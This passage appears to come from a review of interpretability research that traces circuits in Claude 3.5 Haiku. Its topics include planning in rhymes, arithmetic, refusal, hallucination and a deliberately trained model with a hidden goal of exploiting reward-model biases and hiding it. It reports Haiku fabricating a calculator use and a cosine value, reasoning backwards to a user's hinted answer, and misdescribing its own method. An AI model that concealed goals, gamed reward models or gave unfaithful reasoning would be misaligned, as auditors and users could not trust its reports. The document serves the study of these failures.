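Another remedy is to look only at features that are active in a narrow domain. For sums of two numbers below 100, most of the remaining global weights in Haiku are interpretable. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 feeds into features for sums ending in 5, so the connections in the graph for 36 + 59 are part of a pattern that covers many other sums. Outside such domains, Ameisen and colleagues found global connections mostly hard to understand, and nearly all the findings about Claude rest on graphs of individual prompts.

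## Tracing and intervention in Claude 3.5 Haiku: reasoning and planning

A graph for one prompt is a hypothesis about how the model reached one answer, so the main case studies of Haiku pair graphs with interventions on the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features and grouped them into supernodes before measuring the effect of any intervention. This order matters because they group the features by hand, and knowing the results could influence their choices. They also give more weight to changes in the model's answer than to changes in other features, because constrained patching guarantees some of the feature changes in advance.

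### Two-step recall

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would normally work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised the completion from similar sentences in its training text, without using any knowledge about Texas.

The graph contains a two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" supernode, which promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin" and also raise the output "Austin" directly. Some edges bypass "Texas" and run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

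To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activity. With "Dallas" suppressed, "Texas" and "say Austin" weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output the capitals of other states. With "capital" suppressed, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened while "Texas" hardly changed. With "say a capital" suppressed, the model output words that weren't capitals. The model therefore seems to compute the state and the type of answer largely separately, as in the graph.

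The researchers then tried to change the answer to a specific city. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and got a graph of the same shape, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the Dallas prompt refers to California, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. The later part of the computation evidently finds the capital of whichever state the active features represent.

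Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but the team had to inject those features more strongly. The team suggests that these features fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

The swap shows that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributes without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues conclude only that genuine two-step reasoning exists alongside the shortcut. Earlier studies they cite also found two-step recall in some cases but not all.

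The labels omit some detail. One of the "Texas" features is active on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt. Another late feature makes "Austin" less likely in contexts where it is the probable next word. The team often sees such features and suspects they regulate the model's confidence, but is unsure.

A medical prompt also involves an unstated intermediate step. It describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It then asks which one other symptom to ask her about. Haiku answers "visual disturbances", which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but several features for it are active. They get most of their input from the pregnancy features, followed by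 the blood pressure features. The graph also contains features for a competing diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders. If the intervention had merely disrupted the model, there would be no particular reason to expect a symptom of the runner-up diagnosis.

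The graph for another patient, a man with signs of heart failure, was harder to interpret. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, promoted the answer "chest pain" but received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two heart conditions against each other.

### Rhyming couplets

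In these examples, the model needs the intermediate step to produce the next word. The poetry study tested whether Haiku also represents words it will produce several tokens later. When prompted to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in the line. A model could improvise, writing plausible words until the end of the line and only then looking for one that meets both requirements. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the two March papers, reports that the team set out to show that Claude doesn't plan. They expected a graph with separate paths for rhyme and meaning that would meet at the final word.

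The researchers built the graph backwards from "rabbit". Important parts of it are at the newline token between the two lines, before the model has written any of the second line. Features on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme. The full graph also has groups of features for parts of the candidate words, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

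If this graph is right, Haiku has candidate rhymes ready before it starts the line. To find where these features matter, the team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and switched on a "green" feature from another poem's graph, one token position at a time, and checked the prediction for the last word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline, the only position where the planned-word features are active. Attention layers presumably carry the information from there to the later positions that use it.

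The planned word also affects the middle of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted a group of features that are active just before comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model's wording led towards "habit" instead.

The researchers then let the model rewrite the second line from the beginning, and estimated the probability of each final word from 500 samples per experiment. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended sensibly in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

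To check that this wasn't peculiar to one couplet, they injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. Two of the published examples show how the rest of the line changes too:

| Injected feature | After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," | After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Illuminating the peaceful night" | "Nature's symphony, enchanting us all" |
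| "green" | "Upon the meadow's verdant green." | "And all the world is wet and green." |
| "rabbit" | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." | "Soft and slow like a timid hare." |

One line ends in "hare", although the team injected "rabbit". The feature may therefore stand for the animal as much as for the word.

### Why the couplets count as planning

The graphs show "rabbit" features at the newline, and changing them has a clear effect on a word in the middle of the line. Neither result would be expected if Haiku improvised the line.

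A more cautious alternative is that the newline stores only general information that will be useful later, such as the required rhyme and the topic, and that the model still picks the last word at the end of the line. This would explain why rhyme features are active at the newline. It doesn't explain why features for particular words are also active there, or why injecting "green" produces a line that leads up to "green" and breaks the rhyme. If the model chose the last word by its sound only on reaching it, it should have picked a rhyming word instead of "green".

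Lindsey and colleagues stress that Haiku represents more than one possible ending for the line, and that shifting the balance between these endings changes the words it writes before the ending. This suggests that the "rabbit" features are not just a by-product of reading "carrot" and "grab it". If the model had formed a rough expectation of what would follow but never used it, a researcher could still read the future word from the newline, but suppressing the features wouldn't change the line.

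The evidence is weaker on how often Haiku plans this way. The 70% figure shows that Haiku will usually write towards a word that researchers have placed at the newline, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku puts one there by itself. The team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may lack features for the planned words in the other half, or Haiku may sometimes improvise, and the graphs can't show which.

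The plans are also simple, since each is a candidate for the last word of one line. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku seems to represent alternative plans by activating several features at once, and that more complex plans can't all have their own feature. How a model would represent a plan for a paragraph or a program is an open question. Other researchers have since used the same tools to study how much open models plan, but that question is also unresolved.

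### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" correctly with 95. It could have memorised the sum, or it could use the method that children learn in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph fits neither explanation. It has two paths that run in parallel and combine at the end:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Represent an input | A number near 57 | A number ending in 9 |
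| Combine the inputs | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Represent the sum | Near 92 | Ending in 5 |

The researchers call the features in the middle row lookup-table features. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits, and the feature for 6 and 9 supplies the final 5. The rough path is imprecise at every step, but the two paths together determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate of 92 is enough to choose 95 over 85 or 105. Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would work. The model also needs no separate carrying step, because the approximate size of the sum already includes the carried 1.

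The team plots each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums on a square grid. A feature for the approximate sum appears as a diagonal band, since the sum is constant along a diagonal. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 appears as a regular pattern of isolated points.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that aren't arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where a measurement starts at minute 6 and the preceding ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. It is also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and volume numbers increase by one each year, so the model can get the last two digits by adding 36 and 59. The graph for this citation contains five features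 from the simple addition graphs, and also features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

To test the lookup feature in the citation, the team replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. When they suppressed the lookup feature, most of the effect passed through the later features for the sum, and the direct effect on the output was weak. Haiku therefore uses part of the same circuit for a bare sum and for a year in a bibliography. The researchers don't yet know how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

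Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, where the sum is only a step towards the answer. In the graph for this prompt, features for "4 + 5" promote the incorrect output 9. But features that recognise the type of expression favour other paths, in which the 9 becomes an input to the multiplication.

The model's account of its method doesn't match the graph. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Haiku described the school method, including the carried 1. Their graph for the answer in this longer conversation showed the same approximate and last-digit features as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many human descriptions of carrying, which it learned to imitate, but no descriptions of the model's own parallel paths.

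Lindsey and colleagues cite two earlier accounts of how language models do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues described it as a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix and use this shape to add them. The two-path graph looks more like a set of heuristics, but it doesn't rule out a helix, because the features for last digits and approximate size might be pieces of a single geometric structure. Lindsey and colleagues list this possibility among their open questions.

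### Written reasoning

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. Models often also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and earlier experiments had shown that it sometimes doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Haiku for the difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning, using one problem it can solve and one it can't.

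The easy problem requires the square root of 0.64. In the graph, Haiku computes the square root of 64, which is 8, and uses the result in its answer, so the written step matches the computation.

The hard problem requires the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. In one version, Haiku mentions using a calculator in its written reasoning, although it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, and the team concludes that the model probably guessed. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making up an answer without regard for the truth.

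This conclusion is tentative because the graph might have missed a calculation. Haiku might also be making an informed guess. As Lindsey and colleagues note, the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. Its absolute value exceeds 0.9 for about 29% of angles, though such values make up only a tenth of the possible range. A model that had learned this pattern could do somewhat better than a blind guess without calculating the cosine of any particular number.

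In the other version, the user mentions having worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku has to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it works backwards from the user's answer:

$$5x = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The graph contains features for the "4" in the hint, for "5" and for division by 5. They lead to a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8" and then to a "say 8" feature. Haiku presents 0.8 as the cosine, multiplies it by 5 and arrives at 4. The team calls this motivated reasoning.

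A reader could easily miss that 0.8 is fabricated in one piece of reasoning, because it is the correct square root of 0.64 in the other. The true cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so even someone who checked it might take 0.8 for a rounded value.

The interventions support the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the answer moved away from 0.8. Suppressing "4 / 5 → 0.8" or "say 8" made answers starting with 8 less likely. The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user suggested. In the square root problem, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8 and gave the correct final answer, though with some second-guessing.

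Varying the hint shows that it affects the answer and requires no access to the model's internal activity. Earlier studies of unfaithful reasoning relied on similar changes to the prompt or to the written steps. The attribution graph also shows how the hint affects the answer, including the division by 5, and requires only a single prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues see the same pattern in the cosine problem as in the couplet, with the model starting from a target and choosing earlier words to fit. The couplet is stronger evidence of planning, however, because Haiku came up with the target word "rabbit" itself, whereas the target in the cosine problem was already in the prompt.

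The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attends to the hint, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. The team suspects that features related to flattery or to the use of hints play a role, but couldn't observe this. They also started with a suspicious prompt and a clear idea of what they might find. Detecting unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without either, would be much harder.

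### Where to break a line

In October 2025, some of the same researchers studied how Haiku handles a more ordinary task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model decides where to start a new line in text with a fixed width, such as old emails or court rulings. Haiku receives only tokens of varying length and can't see when a line is full the way a person can, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how wide the document's lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

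The main example is a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line ends in "called" and has 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, but only 8 are left. Haiku correctly predicts a newline.

In the attribution graph, features for the lengths of individual tokens combine to activate features for the current position and for the line width. At "called", for example, one active feature responds to positions from about 35 to 55 characters and another to about 45 to 65. The position and width features together activate features for the number of characters remaining. The most influential feature in the graph is active when the next word would make the line too long. Its two strongest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line. It promotes the newline and suppresses "aluminum".

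The model compares position with width in its attention layers, where the March 2025 graphs would have missed it. This time, the team could also trace attention scores back to features. They found attention heads that attend to the previous newline when the current position is slightly below the width of the previous line. Several heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a more precise estimate than any one head alone.

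To test whether the model uses its estimate of the current position, the team replaced the activity that represents 42 characters with the average activity for other counts. This changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the position information strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. The same experiments with the number of characters remaining gave similar results. These results confirm that both quantities matter, as they do in the graph, but they don't test the graph's individual edges.

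Gurnee and colleagues also learned from the graph which quantities to look for in the model's activity. They had first tried to understand the task without a graph, by training simple classifiers to read quantities from this activity. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

Gurnee and colleagues found a simpler description than the attribution graph. Ten features cover positions from 1 to 150 characters, with two or three active at a time. These features approximate one smooth curve, and six dimensions of the residual stream capture 95% of the variation along it. They call the extra pieces in the graph a "complexity tax", which they could avoid here because a character count is easy to define and vary. Finding the corresponding curve, if there is one, would be much harder for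 a concept such as a harmful request.

Line breaking also involves a little planning, since Haiku represents "aluminum" before it writes the newline and uses the word's length to decide whether to break the line. But "aluminum" would have been the next word anyway, so the model needs only its usual prediction and doesn't have to choose words several steps ahead. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can do the task with enough context, and the comparison of open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* indicates that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts newlines.

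## Tracing and intervention in Claude models: refusal, unknown names and a hidden goal

Claude models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. In fine-tuning, Anthropic trains it largely on dialogues between a human and an assistant. Pretraining alone does little to teach a model to refuse requests or admit ignorance, because the model only has to continue the text plausibly. Graphs of these behaviours therefore give some idea of what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

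### Refusing a harmful request

In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise them together, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The prompt doesn't mention the danger, so the model has to supply this knowledge. Its refusals usually start with "I apologize", so the team traced the graph back from the word "I".

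In the graph, features for "bleach", "ammonia" and cleaning activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. These activate "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features, which promote "I". Features for the human-assistant format also contribute. Another group of features represents an assistant warning a user. The assistant and refusal features inhibit this group, although a warning would also be a sensible response. The team suspects that the inhibition comes from fine-tuning the model strongly towards its standard apology.

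The researchers suppressed three groups of features in turn, setting them to minus two or minus three times their original activity:

| Suppressed features | Haiku's response |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | Writes the advertisement, but eventually adds a warning |
| "Harmful request" | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human-assistant format | Warns the user immediately |

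Suppressing the danger features weakened both the refusal and warning features. The model still gave the warning eventually, because the team had suppressed the features only on the prompt's tokens and the model's own text now contained "bleach" and "ammonia" too. When the "harmful request" features were suppressed, the model no longer refused immediately, but its danger features were still active and shaped what it wrote. Removing the assistant features produced a warning. This third result is the most persuasive, because it would be hard to guess in advance but follows from the inhibition in the graph.

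### From particular harms to a general refusal

A single prompt can't show whether Haiku has a separate circuit for each kind of harm, so the researchers used the global weights, corrected for how often features are active together. The features with strong connections into a general "harmful request" feature included ones for particular harms and wrongdoers, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals. Its outgoing connections led to refusal features deeper in the model.

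The corrected weights partly reflect shared activity, so the team also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a dataset for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they also had strong global connections to one another.

Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer hacking, are mostly active on text like that used in pretraining. They feed into "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harm but are mostly active in dialogues when the human asks for something harmful or inappropriate. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features.

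Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning joins concepts the model has already learned. A model can learn what blackmail is from news reports and novels before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning then has to connect blackmail and many other concepts to a new, more general concept of harmful requests, and connect that concept to refusing. This would help explain why a model might refuse requests for harms that were rare in its fine-tuning examples.

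The transcoder result is the weakest part of this argument. A transcoder learns features only for activity that occurs on its training text, and ordinary documents rarely show an assistant declining a request. A transcoder trained on such documents would therefore have few refusal features even if the pretrained model already had a refusal circuit. The difference in where the two kinds of feature are active is better evidence, but it too comes from a fine-tuned model. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

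The team also asks whether the many kinds of harm all feed into one refusal switch or the model represents different reasons for refusing, such as danger and political sensitivity. The vectors that the influential features write into the residual stream form several loose groups by meaning, which suggests something more complicated than one yes-or-no test. This fits work on open models that found several directions controlling refusal.

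### Refusing after the answer has begun

In another case, a user had obscured the subject of a dangerous request. Haiku began to comply and refused only after its first sentence.

When a user makes the same request openly, Haiku refuses at once. Features for the dangerous object combine with the word "make" to activate features for making that object, and these activate the "harmful request" and refusal features. With the obscured request, the graph contains no features for the hidden word's meaning before Haiku writes it, so there is nothing to activate the refusal circuit.

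After Haiku wrote the word, features for the object were active, but features for making it still weren't. The model represented the subject and the request for instructions without combining them. The features for making the object became active only when Haiku restated the request in its own words.

To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the missing features at ten times its later level as soon as the hidden word appeared. The "harmful request" features became active, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Activating general features for the object, at a range of strengths, raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to only 6%. Recognising the subject wasn't enough, because the model also had to connect it to the user's request.

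Even after that connection was in place, the probability that Haiku would refuse at the next opportunity was only about 5%, apparently because it was partway through a sentence. When the sentence ended, the "harmful request" features and features for the start of a new sentence together promoted the word "However", and the refusal followed.

When the team switched off the "new sentence" features but kept attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly, without "However". When attention was free to change, switching off the same features stopped Haiku from refusing at that point. The features therefore seem to matter for the refusal mostly through their effect on attention, which the graph can't show because it treats attention as fixed. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku didn't refuse earlier, because it contains only active features.

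### Refusal through attention

Anthropic's researchers later found a related behaviour in Haiku and traced it through the attention layers. *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes tests in which Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement before each question that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

Even with the harmful statement in the prompt, a "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. Certain attention heads normally attend to the option marked by this feature and carry it forward, but with the statement present, they often attended to the wrong option.

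The researchers traced most of the effect to a single feature, which they called "refuse and redirect" because, in other texts, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the harmful version of the questions, it interacts with features for harmful phrases and reduces attention to the correct option. Suppressing the feature restored accuracy to 93%.

In the other half of the interaction, suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer, but activating it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the redirection. Part of the interaction also involves activity that the features don't reconstruct. Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole study like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

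The team also tested the base model, which hasn't been fine-tuned, and the harmful statement had no effect on its accuracy. This comparison, which the earlier argument lacked, shows that the behaviour depends on training after pretraining. It doesn't show whether that training created the mechanism or extended a similar one in the base model to new situations.

### Names the model doesn't know

Language models often make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. Pretraining encourages this because a confident guess is often the most plausible continuation of a text. Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku with an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a dialogue, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked it in a dialogue which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

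In the graph for this reply, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweigh them and produce the apology. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active in nearly any human-assistant dialogue, so they seem to be on by default. The tokens of the name and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which also feed into the "can't answer" features. The model therefore treats a name as unknown unless something suppresses the "unknown name" features, so it doesn't need to detect that a name is unfamiliar.

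To find what suppresses the "can't answer" features, the team asked Haiku the same question about Michael Jordan. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, and both kinds inhibit the "can't answer" features. Those features were about a tenth as active as on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku answered "Basketball". The Haiku graphs go further than an earlier sparse autoencoder study of known and unknown names, by Ferrando and colleagues, because they trace how such features become active and affect later ones.

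The researchers then changed each group of features on both prompts. The strengths in the table are multiples of normal activity:

| Person | Features changed | Strength | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | Refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | "Chess", 51% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | "Chess", 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | "Chess", 88% |
| Jordan | None | | "Basketball", 99.9% |
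| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | Refusal, 54% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | "Basketball", 99% |

Most of these results agree with the graphs. Activating the "known answer" features made Haiku invent a sport for Batkin, and activating the "can't answer" features made it more likely to refuse than to answer "Basketball" for Jordan.

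The last row doesn't fit the graph, in which "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" features. Activating the "unknown name" features should have pushed Haiku towards refusing, but the "can't answer" features stayed at about 8% of their level on the Batkin prompt. The team couldn't get a refusal this way at any strength that left the model working normally. This mismatch matters more because the team inferred the label "unknown name" from the features' role in the graph. In text examples, the features are simply active on last names.

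The high intervention strengths weaken the evidence. Multiples of 5 to 20 are much higher than those that were enough for the bleach and ammonia prompt, and they take the features far outside their usual range. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. There is good evidence that "known answer" features can switch off a default refusal, but weaker evidence that the groups in the diagram account for most of what happens when Haiku reads an unfamiliar name.

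### A false citation

If a "known answer" feature can suppress the default refusal, it might sometimes do so when the model doesn't know the answer. The team found a likely example when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write.

For comparison, the team asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors. Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper by him. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When they activated these features at five times normal strength, Haiku wrote that Batson had written several papers but still declined to name one. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and invented a work, "The Batson Principle".

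On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Haiku refused to name a paper but still said Karpathy had written numerous influential papers on deep learning. The intervention therefore changed whether the model answered without removing its general knowledge about him.

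Haiku probably recognises the name and treats this as a sign that it will also know the papers. The features that control whether Haiku answers appear to be at least partly separate from those that find the answer, so one set can succeed where the other fails. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether the "known answer" features reflect any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only support a guess based on how familiar the person is. The Karpathy case shows one way hallucination can happen, and there may be others that don't involve these features.

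### A model with a hidden goal

The remaining case study examines a variant of Haiku that Marks and colleagues deliberately trained to pursue a bad goal, exploiting the flaws of reward models (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses during training, and it can have biases, such as preferring answers of a certain style whether or not they are better.

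The researchers first trained Haiku on fictional documents about a supposed Oxford University study that had found odd biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and legal answers that tell the user to call 911. Further fine-tuning rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases but not others, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had not been directly trained to act on. It seemed to have learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, which it concealed when asked.

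Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text and the fictional documents, with no dialogues. One feature clearly represented the biases, since in documents it was active almost only where the text discussed the Oxford study or the biases.

The researchers then presented 100 short questions and statements both as dialogues and as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues but in only one plain prompt, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features that the team linked to the biases were each active in between 19 and 100 of the dialogues and in at most 3 of the plain prompts.

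The team concludes that the model represents the biases whenever it acts as the assistant, whatever the subject. Alternatively, the dialogue format, which was absent from the transcoder's training data, may activate some features for no meaningful reason. This is less plausible because suppressing the bias features changed the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

When asked for a one-line poem, the model often added a second rhyme about the task. At the end of the requested poem, the probability of this addition was about 48%. Suppressing the bias features reduced it to about 12% and made the model much more likely to end its answer there. In the graph for this example, the bias features get most of their input from features for the dialogue format. The bias features and poetry features together activate features for adding a note to a finished text.

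The same intervention worked on a question about top law schools. After listing the schools, the model in 42% of samples told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged them to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%, although the team took only 50 samples.

The chocolate example was less clear. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, had stronger paths to "chocolate". Fine-tuning had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes, and Lindsey and colleagues think this built a direct habit alongside the general goal. The goal therefore explains only part of this behaviour.

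### Which parts needed control of training

To create the hidden goal, Marks and colleagues had to control the model's training. They chose the documents, rewarded the biased answers and penalised confessions. The commercial Haiku model didn't go through this process, so the bias circuit isn't a finding about it.

Finding the feature was easier because the team also knew what was in the training text. They included the fictional documents when they trained the transcoder, and the feature's strongest examples came from text about the Oxford study, so it was easy to label. An investigator looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know which documents to include. Building the graphs and suppressing the features, by contrast, required only access to the model's internal activity.

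With an open model, outsiders have both kinds of access. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the hidden-goal model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They trained it on the same fictional documents, which describe 52 biases. They then replaced the original fine-tuning with a simpler method, training the model to prefer the more biased of two answers. Finally, they used the same method to train it to hide its goal when questioned. The model also acted on biases they had left out of the preference training, and after the last stage it almost never confessed.

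Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model with an existing sparse autoencoder from the company Goodfire, which had not been trained on the fictional documents. They found one feature that was active both on those documents and when the model exploited several different biases, for example when it recommended films, encouraged users to vote or added needless decimal places. In the original Llama, however, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, so how to label it is much less obvious than for the feature in Haiku. The evidence is also weaker, because it only shows when the feature is active, whereas the Haiku team showed that suppressing their features reduced the biased behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether finding the feature would have led an investigator to the hidden goal.

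Since then, *AuditBench* (2026) has added 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. Anthropic released the 56 models and built the same set from Qwen3-32B. Outsiders therefore have many models with planted behaviours to study, but tracing one with an attribution graph is harder because both base models are much larger than those Hanna and colleagues reported their library could handle.

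## Claude 3.5 Haiku against a smaller model, and why it was chosen

Nearly all the findings about Claude come from one model, so they don't show which mechanisms depend on its size or training. Anthropic's March 2025 papers include two limited comparisons with a smaller model, one on how far different languages share features and one on addition.

### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. If a model learned the concept of smallness separately in each language, the attribution graphs for the three prompts would share few features.

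The three graphs contain largely the same circuit. Features for smallness and features for antonyms activate features for largeness, and most of these are active in many languages. Other features, such as those that respond to an opening quotation mark in French, track the language of the text and activate features that promote the word for "large" in that language.

The supernodes the team labelled multilingual contain 27 features, of which 20 are active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appear in all three pruned graphs, because a feature can be active without influencing the answer enough to be kept in the pruned graph. Haiku therefore represents the question similarly in each language, but the features with the most influence on the answer vary more.

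English also has a special role. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents, which depend more on language-specific output features. The features for an English quotation mark work mostly by suppressing other features that would hold back the English word. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether models "think in English". The team concluded that Haiku's concepts are multilingual but English is its default output.

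The graphs omit an important step. The antonym features seem to affect the largeness features by changing where attention heads attend, but the method treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their approach. They could still test the antonym features by changing them in the model.

### Changing one part of the question

The circuit has three parts: the operation (finding an antonym), the word it applies to ("small") and the language. The team replaced the features for each part in turn:

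| Part replaced | New features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Those of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two results are the best evidence for a shared circuit. The team took the new features from English prompts, yet those features produced French answers to the French prompt and Chinese answers to the Chinese one. We would have no reason to expect this if each language had its own circuit.

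The synonym features needed an unnaturally high strength, six times their activity on the prompt they came from. As with the unknown names, this makes it harder to judge how much the features contribute in normal use. But the answer changed at about the same strength in all three languages, roughly four times that activity, which also suggests a common mechanism.

### Overlap on translated paragraphs

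A single sentence about opposites says little about languages in general. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded which features were active anywhere in the text. They then computed the overlap between two versions at each layer:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\left|F_1 \cap F_2\right|}{\left|F_1 \cup F_2\right|}$$

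$F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of features active on the two versions. The numerator is the number of features active on both, and the denominator is the number active on at least one. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are shared, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or one third. As a baseline, the team computed the same measure for unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages.

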